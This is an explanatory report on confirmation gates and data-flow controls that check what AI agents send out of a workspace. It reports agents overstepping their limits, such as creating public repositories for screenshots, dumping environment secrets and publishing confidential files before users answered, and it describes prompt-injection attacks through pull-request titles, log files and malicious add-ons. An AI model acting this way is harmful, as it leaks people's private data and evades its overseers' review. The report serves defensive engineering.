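# Checking and confirming what AI agents send out of a workspace: previews, content hashes and expiry

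## How does an AI agent send data out of a workspace, and what does a confirmation gate do?

A confirmation gate is software that holds whatever an AI agent is about to send out of a person's or company's files and mail, shows a reviewer the exact content, and releases it only if the reviewer approves. In stricter designs, the approval covers only that content and expires if it isn't used within a short time. Such gates became necessary fairly recently, as people began giving agents access to mailboxes, shared drives and accounts for office work. That access usually includes some way to send data to the outside world.

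In this report, an agent is a language model that acts through software tools such as a mail client, a file store or a web browser. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives the arguments to run it with. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next call. The agent's workspace is the files, mail, messages and accounts it is allowed to read on the user's behalf. An outbound action is any action that lets data reach someone or something outside the workspace, such as sending an email, uploading a file or commenting on a public website.

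Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to reconcile the quarter's supplier invoices and email the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent opens the invoices, compares them with the company's ledger and builds a workbook. The first sheet holds the totals. The second holds the line items behind them, along with the suppliers' bank details. The agent then writes this tool call:

```
tool:        send_email
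to:          auditor@example.com
subject:     Supplier reconciliation
body:        Please find the summary totals attached.
attachment:  reconciliation.xlsx
```

Those five lines omit most of what would leave the company. The file name stands for a whole workbook, including its second sheet, and the sending account comes from the mail tool's settings. The payload is everything that would be sent, along with its routing details: recipients, text, attachments with their contents, destination and sending account. Here the tool call looks like exactly what the manager asked for, but the payload breaks the instruction.

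### How private data gets out

The invoice task combines private data (the ledger and the bank details), text written by outsiders (the suppliers' invoices) and a way to send (the mail tool). An attacker needs all three, but an agent can send private data out by mistake even without the outsiders' text.

An attacker can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read. A language model receives the manager's request and the text of a supplier's invoice in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell instructions in one from instructions in the other, so the agent may follow the attacker's. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying fault "attribution confusion".

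OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes an attack demonstrated on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. Security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University put a malicious instruction in the title of a pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting review. Anthropic's automated security reviewer read the title and posted its own API key, the secret that identifies it to a paid service, as a comment. The same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub. Because the agents could leak secrets through the comment function they used for ordinary work, Guan didn't need a server to collect them.

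Qu and colleagues describe how data can also leak without an attacker, when one tool call reads it and a later call carries it across a boundary. For example, an agent might load credentials while debugging and then include them in an outgoing email. They stress that this can happen even when every tool call fits the user's intent, as with the second sheet of the workbook. An attacker can also cause this kind of leak. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and a planted line in a log file makes the agent add secret settings to the report. The user chose both the tool and the recipient, so a check on only those two would not detect the added settings.

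An AI agent can leak data during routine work, as in a case from November 2026 that Udinmwen (2026) reported for TechRadar in *'I leaked secrets'*. An AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a code review, so it collected all of the computer's variables, the named settings in which software often keeps passwords. It leaked live production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system, and later admitted the leak. It had also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. TechRadar tags the story with NordLayer, a seller of network security software, and with that company's AI Scout product, which suggests that the story came from vendor research. Because the sourcing is weak, the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

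*PixelLeak*, a first-hand report published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had put on GitHub in public view. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how this happened. Developers had asked their agents to make a change and show a before and after. GitHub's command-line program could write text into a pull request but could not attach a picture. A person would have dragged the picture into a browser window, but the agents worked in a terminal, so they created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull request. Some of the images showed customer billing records and an internal payments console.

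Glow reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory and recorded the agent's reasoning, which ended "so I created a new public repo". The evidence is therefore much stronger than in TechRadar's case. A gate would have helped here, because the developers saw two pictures in the pull request but were not asked beforehand about a public upload.

Nobody has a good estimate of how common such leaks are. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for the data security company Cyera. They counted 188 incidents in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. They classed 22 incidents as exposure of data and secrets, and 137 as damage such as deleted databases and lost money. Their category counts add up to 218 rather than 188, so the 22 can't be converted into a reliable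 percentage. At least one of their examples also concerns a database that was open to the public rather than an agent that sent something. They expect heavy under-reporting, which seems right, because a company that contains a leaked key quickly has little reason to tell anyone.

Simulations give much higher figures. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the security company Cyberhaven, which sells protection against such leaks, tested five AI models on simulated corporate publishing tasks, and the agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100. The test measures how often agents leak when a task gives them both the secret and the means to publish it, so it is little help in estimating how often ordinary work gives them both.

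### The steps of the gate

A gate deals with both routes in the same way, since it looks at what is about to leave and does not need to know why the agent wants to send it. For the invoice email it would work through these steps:

1. Hold. The gate receives the call to `send_email`, takes a copy of the full payload, including the workbook itself, and sends nothing yet.
2. Scan. Software searches the copy for passwords, account numbers, personal data and similar material. Here it should find the bank details on the second sheet.
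3. Check the data-flow rules. Such a rule states which data may reach which destination, given where the data came from; a rule that lets ledger totals but not supplier records go to the auditor depends on the workbook's lineage, the record of the sources that went into it.
4. Preview. The gate builds a display from the payload, with the recipient, the sending account, the text and both sheets of the workbook. It also computes a short fingerprint of the same payload, the content hash.
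5. Confirm. The finance manager says yes or no, and the gate stores a yes together with the content hash and the time.
6. Compare hash and time. Immediately before sending, the gate computes the hash afresh from the payload it is about to release and checks that it equals the stored one. It also checks that the confirmation has not expired.
7. Send. The gate, and not the agent, hands the email to the mail server, and it marks the confirmation as spent.
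8. Record. The gate logs what left, where it went, who agreed and when.

This order follows engineering sense more than any standard. Scanning and rules come before the preview so that software can refuse some messages without taking up anyone's time, and so that the preview can point the reviewer to whatever the scan found. The comparison comes just before sending because the payload might change while the manager is reading it, or between approval and release. For example, the agent might revise its draft, or another program might save a new version of the workbook.

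In the invoice case, the manager should notice the second sheet and refuse. The agent can then remove the sheet and try again, but the corrected email is a new payload with a new hash, so it goes through the gate again from the first step.

### What a hash does and does not do

A cryptographic hash function is a fixed, public calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of set length. The same input gives the same output on every computer, but changing even one character of the input gives an output with no visible resemblance to the first. Designers also aim to make it practically impossible to find two different inputs with the same output, so the short string can stand in for the long message.

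SHA-256, a widely used function of this kind, produces 256 bits, which programmers normally write as 64 characters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which issued the standard, publishes test values so that anyone can check a program against them. For the three letters "abc" the value is:

```
ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223
b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad
```

Even a workbook of several megabytes has a hash of only 64 characters, so the gate can store the hash of what the manager approved and later compare it with the hash of the outgoing payload. The comparison works only if the gate always writes the same payload as the same bytes, called its canonical form.

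A hash does not hide the content. Nobody can reverse it, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches. An invoice total below one million pounds, counted to the penny, has at most 100 million possible values, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in minutes. A log that keeps bare hashes of short, predictable messages may therefore reveal those messages. Hashing also does not encrypt the email, which travels as it would have without the gate.

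A matching hash at the sixth step shows that the payload about to leave is the one the manager confirmed, but not whether its content should be sent. If the manager overlooked the second sheet with the bank details, the hash will still match and the sheet will be sent with the rest of the workbook.

### What the gate must hold

A confirmation gate works only if the agent can't send the email some other way. The first requirement is therefore that only the gate has the sending credentials (the password, key or token that the mail server accepts as proof of the right to send). An agent that has these credentials, or can read them in a file, can contact the mail server directly, and the gate would neither check nor log the email.

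Agents often have access to credentials. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity describes a run in which the agent read and displayed secrets from a settings file, probed several Telegram chats and called outside services, all without a specific confirmation step. This is one person's account, but the pattern is familiar to specialists. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of agent assessments by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team repeatedly found the same four faults: missing access control, tools that can run arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing network traffic, and secrets stored in plain text.

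Any of the four can let an agent bypass a confirmation gate, and the risk is greater when they are combined. An agent that can run its own code, read a key and open a network connection can build a second mail tool that bypasses the gate.

One remedy is a credential proxy, a separate program that keeps the real key and adds it to a request only after the request has passed the checks, so the agent never sees the key. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, discusses such proxies alongside network limits in an interview with Zorz (2026), *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. The proxy protects the company's own mail account but can't stop an upload to a site that requires no key, so the network must also block every outgoing connection that doesn't pass through the gate.

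The gate should also run under a different account from the agent, and preferably on a different machine, so that the agent cannot edit the rules, replace the stored hash, change the clock or press the confirm button. Instructing the agent to ask before sending is not enough, because the model that has to follow that instruction also reads the suppliers' invoices. Adding a second model as judge is not enough either. NVIDIA found that attackers routinely subvert both kinds of safeguard.

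Many agents load add-ons written by strangers, and an add-on can do things that its description omits. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-ons in which 26.1 per cent had at least one security vulnerability. They also cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons on one marketplace, ClawHub, to steal credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A gate that inspects only tool calls would let through a harmless-looking request to a malicious add-on, which could then open its own connection. The limits on outgoing traffic therefore have to apply to add-ons as well as to the agent.

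Even a well-placed gate does not stop data from going to the language model. When the agent reads the ledger, the text goes to whoever runs the model, which for many companies is an outside provider, and there is no tool call for the gate to hold. Halamish and Tokarev argue that prompts and intermediate outputs need the same protection as the records behind them, and they report that organisations increasingly want the model to run inside an environment they control. In the TechRadar case, the assistant read whole configuration files over ten sessions, and a gate on outgoing messages would not have stopped the reading. A company has to decide which files an agent may open, and where the model runs, before the agent starts work.

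## Which outgoing actions should be held, and what can scanning their content detect?

The finance manager's agent tried to send its workbook by email, but it could have sent the same data by several other routes. A gate's designer therefore has to start by listing every route out of the workspace. The gate also needs rules for choosing which actions to hold, because a reviewer who had to approve every web search would soon give up, and a scanner to inspect the content of those actions.

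### The ways out

These are the main routes in office work and programming:

| Route | Ordinary use | How data can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Sending a report to an auditor | In the text and attachments, to every address, including blind copies |
| Chat | Posting an update in a channel shared with a supplier | Every member of the channel can read it, including people who join later |
| File sharing | Letting a client open a folder | No file moves, but outsiders gain access to whatever the folder holds |
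| Web requests | Searching the web or filling in a form | In search terms, form fields and web addresses |
| Rendered links and images | Showing a chart in an answer | The program that displays the answer fetches the chart from an address that may contain data |
| Code pushes | Uploading a change to a code-hosting site | In files, comments and the older versions that the site keeps |
| Shell commands | Running a script or installing a package | Any program that the command starts can open its own connection |

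A gate on the mail tool covers only the first row, and some agents have no mail tool. *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), summarizes tests that the institute ran with its Korean counterpart. One of the tested agents is a publishing agent that works with a blog and a code-hosting service. Another handles bookings, payments and messages to business partners through a chat service and a web browser.

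An agent can leak internal data by publishing it, without sending any email. *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, by Olejnik, describes a case on ClawdINT.com, an open platform where AI agents research current events and post assessments. While doing its normal job, an agent posted a well-structured analysis and correctly named its source, an internal threat-intelligence platform at a cybersecurity firm, to which the agent apparently had access.

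Web searches can also leak private information. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung and Pardinas, 2026) tested research agents at the software company ServiceNow on questions that mix private documents with public web pages. The agents frequently leaked private information through their external queries. For example, an agent that reads a confidential memo and then searches for a competitor's name and "takeover rules" reveals the memo's subject to the search engine.

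Rendered images can send data out without a tool call, so they are easy to overlook. If an agent's answer contains an image address, the chat window or mail program that displays the answer often fetches the image immediately. The request sends the full address, including any data the agent wrote into it, to the server named in the address. The usual fix is to load images only from an approved list of servers.

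### Closing the remaining routes

Nobody can list every program that might open a connection, so the remaining routes need default-deny network rules, which refuse every outgoing connection except those on an approved list.

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) describes how the company's OpenShell software restricts what an agent can send out. OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox, a confined environment, and sends all its traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections and can refuse them. The proxy blocks any destination not listed in its policy. The policy also lists which programs may use each destination, so a script the agent has just written cannot use a connection meant for an organization's own tools. For some connections, the proxy decrypts the traffic and checks each web request. It can then allow GET requests, which fetch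 data, and refuse POST or PUT requests, which upload it. It logs every refusal with the destination, the program and the reason.

The page is sales material and reports no tests, though default deny is long-established practice in network security. Distinguishing fetches from uploads gives less protection than it seems to, because a GET request also sends its address to the server, and the address can contain data. An approved site may also have public areas. In the GitHub cases described earlier, agents leaked keys and screenshots through a site that their developers had good reason to approve. Network rules should therefore block whatever the agent does not need and direct the remaining posts, uploads and pushes to the gate.

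Malicious add-ons are another reason for default deny. *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports a survey of more than 540,000 software packages and add-ons by the security company OX Security. Among the agent skills (packages of instructions that extend an agent) that the company flagged as suspicious, 44 per cent contained instructions to send data outside. The share among all skills must be much lower. These instructions look like ordinary tool instructions, so the agent may well follow them, but default deny would still block a connection to an unlisted server.

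### Why the agent should not choose

It would be simpler to let the agent decide when to ask its user for approval. The Cyberhaven test from November 2026 came close to trying this. Business Quarter describes a simulated marketing department in which each agent had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could open the internal documents they needed, which included confidential board papers and customer data. According to 商傳媒, the models were DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1, and the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality.

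The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accounted for 57 of the 87 leaks, in 60 of the 100 runs. The other two models accounted for 30 leaks in 40 runs. In 16 of the open-weight models' runs, entire confidential files became public. The agents often recognised during the task that material was confidential but leaked it anyway.

An agent could ask the simulated user for permission, but the researchers had programmed this user to tell the agent to use its own judgement. In 69 of the 87 leaking runs, the agent never raised the relevant material with the user. In 54 cases it published before the user had responded.

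In the test, most of the leaking agents gave the simulated user no chance to stop them. The test can't show how often a real person would have stopped a leak, because the simulated user never refused anything. A gate that held every publication would have put all 100 reports in front of a reviewer, regardless of how the agent assessed them.

The main count looks fairly reliable. Human reviewers checked 29 runs, found that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the automated classification in 26. But all the runs used one simulated company and one task. Cyberhaven (2026) also has a direct commercial interest, because it announced its own product for this problem, Agentic Data Security, on 5 November, shortly before the test reached the press. The researchers did not test that product, so the figures are not evidence that it works.

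More capable agents may not solve the problem. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated workplaces that measures whether agents pass on information that does not belong in the context of the task. According to LeadDev, higher task completion often went with more leakage. One plausible reason is that an agent that collects more material for a fuller report also has more to leak.

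### What should trigger a hold

A gate can decide whether to hold a message using facts it verifies independently, starting with the recipient. It compares each address with the company's own domains and with the addresses the user has written to before. An external domain means the data would leave the company. A new recipient may be a typo or an address an attacker planted. The auditor in the invoice example is external but known, so a gate that held only messages to new recipients would release the workbook.

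Nylas provides email accounts for AI agents, and its *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* describes rules that run before a message reaches the mail provider. The rules can match a recipient's address, domain or top-level domain (such as .com). They cover the To, CC and BCC fields as well as the envelope, the separate list of recipients that mail servers use for delivery. Another condition distinguishes new messages from replies, so a company can restrict an agent to conversations it is already part of. If a rule blocks a message, Nylas doesn't deliver it or store a sent copy. The rules apply only to mail sent through Nylas.

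Recipient rules are easy to get wrong when a message has several recipients. In Nylas, the condition "is not" applies only if no recipient matches the value. A rule that blocks mail whose recipient domain "is not" the company's would therefore not block a message addressed to both a colleague and an outsider. The safe rule tests each recipient separately and holds the message if any fails.

Volume is a useful trigger for holding an action when neither the recipient nor the content looks unusual. Cyberhaven's *How to Prevent AI Agents from Exfiltrating Sensitive Data* (2026) recommends recording how much each agent normally sends, and where. It treats a sudden call to an unfamiliar service, or a transfer far above the agent's usual volume, as a stronger signal than any single content match. The post gives no data to support this, and a new agent has no history to compare with.

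A fixed limit on the number of requests can catch some extreme cases. In a stress test by the start-up Trajectory Labs, which 商傳媒 also reports, an agent running on Gemini 4 Argon looked for the answer to a mathematics problem that did not exist. It sent more than 36,000 requests in three hours to the systems of the research group Epoch AI. At that average rate, a limit of 1,000 requests an hour would have stopped it after about five minutes.

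### Running totals

A limit on each message does not stop a large transfer that the agent splits into small ones. If the gate holds any email with more than 500 customer records, forty emails with 450 records each would take 18,000 records out of the company without being held. An agent may split a transfer for an innocent reason, such as a mail server that refuses large attachments.

To prevent this, the gate can keep a running total. It adds the amount in the pending payload to the amount that has already left in a set period, and compares the sum with the limit:

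```
hold if:  records sent in the last 24 hours
          + records in this payload  >  500
```

The first email passes with 450 records. The second would bring the total to 900, so the gate holds it.

The period should be a rolling one. If the counter resets at midnight, an agent can send almost 500 records just before midnight and the same number just after. A second total over a month catches slower leaks. The gate also has to add each payload to the total before releasing it. Otherwise, two emails that arrive together will both pass because the gate checks each against the old total.

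The most useful total for the gate to keep is how much data has left a given source, such as the customer database, by any route. A separate total for each recipient misses a transfer spread over ten recipients, and a total for mail alone misses data sent through chat. To calculate the total for a source, the gate must trace where the data in each payload came from.

Limits on totals work for records, files and bytes, but they do little against the kind of leak Gurung and Pardinas studied, because a few short search queries can reveal a company's plans while staying far below any volume limit.

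### How scanners recognise sensitive content

Four methods are common, and most products combine several of them.

**Patterns with checksums.** A payment card number usually has 16 digits, but so do many order numbers, so the scanner also tests the checksum, an arithmetic check built into card numbers to catch typing errors. Working from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. In a valid number, the sum is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits become one 8 and seven 2s, and the other eight digits stay 1. The sum is 30, so the number passes.

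Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers would pass the checksum. International bank account numbers, like those on the workbook's second sheet, have a stricter check, which about one in 97 random candidates passes. But a number can pass without belonging to anyone. Programmers use the card number above for testing, for example. Cyberhaven makes the same point about US Social Security numbers, saying that a rule that matches the format cannot distinguish a developer's synthetic data from real customer records.

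**Exact matching** avoids that confusion by comparing the payload with known records. For example, the company exports every supplier's account number, removes the spaces and stores a hash of each one. The scanner removes the spaces from each candidate number in the payload, hashes it and looks up the result. Account numbers are short enough to guess, so the hash should include a secret key. A match is strong evidence, but the method misses the numbers of suppliers added since the last export and any number the agent has shortened or rewritten in an unexpected form.

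**Document fingerprints** find copied passages. The scanner cuts a confidential document into overlapping runs of, for example, eight words, and stores a hash of each run. A document of 1,000 words has 993 such runs. If an agent copies a 50-word paragraph into an email, 43 of those runs appear in the email, and the scanner can report the source. Changing one word in the middle of the paragraph removes only eight of the 43 matches. A paraphrase changes at least one word in nearly every run, so almost none of them match.

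**Trained classifiers** look for kinds of text, such as contracts, medical notes or board papers. A program learns from many examples that people have labelled, then gives each new text a score. The scanner raises an alert when the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold finds more sensitive messages but raises more false alarms. Classifiers can recognise a board paper that nobody has fingerprinted, but they do worse on documents unlike their training examples, such as those in another language.

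A general language model can also act as the classifier, but two leading models did poorly in one small experiment. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gave them a US tax rule that allows only half of a meal expense to be deducted, and asked whether database queries broke it. The models also saw each query's results. Each setting used ten queries, five of which broke the rule, and accuracy never exceeded 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. GPT 5.5 did better than the other model only by rejecting every query. DAPLab was presenting its own alternative to such checks. The task was also harder than spotting a bank account number, because the models had to work out which receipts each result was based on.

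Confidential information is hard for any content scanner to detect in summaries and calculated figures. The sentence "Our largest supplier has agreed to wait three months for payment" contains no account number and might not share a phrase with any document. The Cyberhaven leaks included information of this kind, taken from confidential records and put into new text. DAPLab points out that output filters can catch some sensitive values but cannot determine whether a total or summary was derived in a permitted way. That requires a record of the data's sources, which the next section covers.

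Scanners can also fail because they can't read the payload. A pattern rule can't match text in an image until other software converts it into characters, and that software makes mistakes on small or blurred print. This matters for leaks like the GitHub screenshots, where the billing records were in images. Compressed or encoded text has to be unpacked first, and the scanner can't open an encrypted file without the key. The safe fix is to hold anything the scanner can't read, but many scanners report only whether they found a match, so an unreadable file looks the same as a clean one.

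### A deployed case: Workspace Studio

Workspace Studio is a Google product in which employees build flows, automatic sequences of steps that can use the Gemini model and act on mail, files, chat and calendars. Administrators can write data-protection rules, which the software checks before each step runs. It then blocks the step, pauses the run until the user approves, or lets the run continue and records the event. If several rules apply, it takes the strictest action. Its content detectors include predefined data types, text patterns and word lists.

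A rule can check the sources a step refers to, the inputs it receives, or the audience for its output. Google's documentation compares these options using the example of a flow that monitors a confidential spreadsheet, uses Gemini to draft an email from a harmless part of a changed row, and sends the draft to a group that includes an outsider.

- If the rule blocks sensitive inputs, the email goes out, because neither the row data nor the draft is sensitive.
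- If the rule also covers sources, the run stops at the drafting step, because the spreadsheet is confidential even though the data taken from it is not.
- If the rule blocks sensitive inputs or any external audience, the run stops at the sending step.

Of the three rules, only the source rule is triggered by the confidential spreadsheet, but it stops a harmless email. Google warns that this option can be too restrictive, because if any text in a message triggers the rule, a step that uses only the sender's address triggers it too. The input rule allows more useful work but is vulnerable to the paraphrase problem.

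The documentation is unusually frank about what the software does not scan:

- Drive files and Gmail messages that appear only as links, including files that a user links to in a prompt for Gemini.
- Workspace sources that Gemini finds on its own.
- Files that belong to someone outside the organisation.
- Extracted text beyond the first 10 MB in a step.

The gap for sources that Gemini finds is the most serious for agents, because much of an agent's work is choosing which files to read. A later rule on inputs would still examine the text that Gemini wrote from those files, where it could catch a copied account number but would probably miss a summary. Links cause a different problem, because a short email with a link to a shared folder can give the recipient far more than its text contains.

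The audience check can also miss external recipients. Google says the software might not recognise a file as external when it is shared in Drive with a group that has members outside the company. A gate that relies on an external-domain trigger should therefore expand each group into its members before deciding whether to hold the action.

### What false alarms mean for block, redact or ask

Most outgoing messages are harmless, so even an accurate scanner raises more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages a day, of which 0.5 per cent contain something that should not leave. The scanner detects 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. With rounding, one day looks like this:

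| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 247 | 9,753 | 10,000 |

Only about one alert in five flags a message that is actually sensitive. Better detection hardly changes that share, because a scanner that found all 50 sensitive messages would still raise 199 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would leave about 20 false alarms, and roughly seven alerts in ten would then be correct.

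Combining triggers can reduce false alarms. If the gate holds a message only when the scan finds something and the recipient is new, and one harmless message in ten goes to a new recipient, false alarms fall from 199 to about 20. However, sensitive messages to familiar recipients, such as the invoice email to the auditor, then go out without confirmation. Combining triggers therefore makes sense for weak signals, such as a middling classifier score, but an exact match with a supplier's bank account should be enough on its own to hold a message.

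If the gate blocked all 247 messages, it would stop 199 pieces of legitimate work every day, and employees would look for ways around it. Blocking suits cases where an error is unlikely or a leak would do serious harm, such as a live password in a message to an outsider. Asking for confirmation is less disruptive when the scanner is wrong, but four requests in five would be needless, and reviewers who see too many needless requests stop reading them carefully. Cyberhaven recommends requiring confirmation for only a few kinds of action, such as data exports and external transmissions, and telling the user what data is involved and why the action needs review. In Workspace Studio, administrators can add their own message to a block but not to a request for approval, where the user has a decision to make.

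Redaction means removing the sensitive part of a message and sending the rest. It works well for a stray account number in an ordinary email, but badly when the sensitive part is the point of the message or when the scanner has found only some of it. In the invoice example, the gate could delete the bank details it recognised and still send the confidential line items beside them. Redaction also changes the payload, so it has to happen before the preview and content hash are created.

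The figures in the table are invented, and a company needs its own to choose sensibly. It can get them by running a new rule for a few weeks in a mode that only records matches, like the audit setting in Workspace Studio, and having someone check a sample of them. The sample should also include messages that didn't match, because the log leaves out any leaks the scanner missed.

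## How can a rule follow sensitive data from its source to an outgoing message?

Content scanners tend to miss summaries, so software can also mark data when the agent reads it and carry the mark through every copy, summary and calculation. When the agent tries to send something, the gate checks the marks as well as the text. Security researchers call this information-flow control. Its mathematics dates back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning.

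### Labels and the check at the exit

Microsoft's post *Information-flow control* describes adding the method to the company's agent software. The software labels each piece of data the agent reads, computes labels for derived data from the labels of its sources, and checks the labels before each tool call.

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. The simplest version has two values, public and secret, but a list of permitted readers is more useful in an office. For an email, the list can be the sender and the recipients. When the agent combines two sources, only people who could read both may read the result, so the new list is the intersection of the old ones.

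In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who may not see the figures yet but is curious about them, has also written. The agent reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco:

```
email from Priya:   {Alex, Priya}
email from Marco:   {Alex, Marco}
draft reply:        {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
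recipient:          Marco, who is not in {Alex}
```

The gate can't release this reply without a decision. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the draft's list would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out at once. The check doesn't depend on the draft's wording, so it works for a paraphrase or a translation, as long as the software recorded that the agent read Priya's email.

An integrity label states whether an outsider could have written or altered the data. If the agent combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. A rule can then set different requirements for different arguments of a tool call. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, give the example of an agent that pays an invoice. The amount may come from the invoice, but the choice of account must come from the user. (Their own system is a trained model that learns such distinctions from outcomes,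 so it does not enforce them as fixed rules.)

Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a chat channel uses both kinds of label. It allows the post if only trusted data influenced the call, or if every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access. The exception for trusted data exists because no planted instruction can have caused such a call, so the user presumably wanted it. This is reasonable protection against attackers, but an agent that has read only trusted internal files can still attach the wrong one by mistake, and the policy would let it through. A gate meant to catch accidents too should compare the recipients with the reader list every time.

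### Why labels spread

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used when it wrote a sentence. The safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything in the context, so the label can only become stricter. Once Alex's agent has read the emails from Priya and Marco, the list for anything it writes is {Alex}. Every later message needs a decision, even a reply that tells Priya only what she wrote.

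This is called over-tainting, or label creep. If it goes far enough, the user has to approve almost everything, as if there were no labels.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents working on tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under a sensitive label. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, routing everything through a coordinating agent raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct connections. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered it. But labels kept spreading even with ideal connections, so the researchers conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way of letting more people read the data. The simulation did not use a language model, and the size of these effects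 in real use is unknown.

### Hiding data from the model that plans

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits the spread by keeping most data away from the model that chooses the actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe how it works in *CaMeLoT* (2026). A planning model sees only trusted input, chiefly the user's request, and writes a short program of tool calls, which an interpreter runs. When a step involves reading untrusted text, such as finding a client's name in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools and stores the answer in a variable.

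Each variable carries a record of its sources and its permitted readers. Whenever the program calls a tool, a policy written as ordinary code checks those records. The records spread only through the program's own variables, so a confidential email restricts only the messages built from it. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program that can reject an unsafe plan before any tool runs. The check simplifies loops, so it also rejects some safe plans.

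The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data, which makes some tasks harder. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

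In a separate test, CaMeL cut the average success rate of prompt injections from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed. Every attack that got past CaMeL exploited the same fault. One agent correctly treated text as untrusted data but then included it in its instructions to another agent, which mistook it for a user's request. The researchers fixed this by sending data between agents through a separate channel that preserves its labels, and no attack succeeded after that.

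A data-flow rule has the same weakness, because a gate can't apply it to text that no longer carries a record of where it came from after passing between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any rules about who may read what, so their figures measure how well it protects the agent's plan, not how well its reader lists prevent leaks.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. It hides a tool result from the agent only if reading the result would make the label on the agent's context stricter. The agent can choose to look at hidden data, but its later actions then fall under the stricter label. It can also ask a model without tools a question about the hidden data that has a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no reveals at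 most one bit of information, so a policy may accept it where it would reject free text.

Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify an invoice total below one million pounds to the penny, so a gate that accepts such answers should keep a running count of them for each source.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Against an unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded, while none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. But FIDES completed far fewer banking tasks, 52.5 per cent compared with 98.8 per cent for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent under comparable policies completed only 37.5 per cent, so hiding data let FIDES complete some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise have prevented.

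FIDES tracks data that the agent puts into a message, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an agent emails the auditor only when the totals don't match, the email's arrival reveals the mismatch, whatever the email contains. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by giving every step in a conditional branch the label of the data that decided the branch. As a result, more actions are restricted.

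In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft later measured how many decisions such a system requires from a person. They built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES and told it the labels and policies in advance so that it could plan around them. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7 per cent with about 37.

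Users have fewer actions to approve partly because they can vouch for a source once. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can mark the email as trusted instead of approving ten separate actions. This lifts only the integrity label, so limits on who may read the data still apply. The count of approvals optimistically assumes that the user approves every legitimate request and stops every attack.

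### Rules about steps and rules about records

Some rules don't use labels. Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* documents a language for describing forbidden sequences in the log of an agent's run. One example raises an error when a message containing an API key is followed by a call that opens a pull request or posts a comment. The `->` operator matches the order of events, and the rule doesn't test whether the later call used the key.

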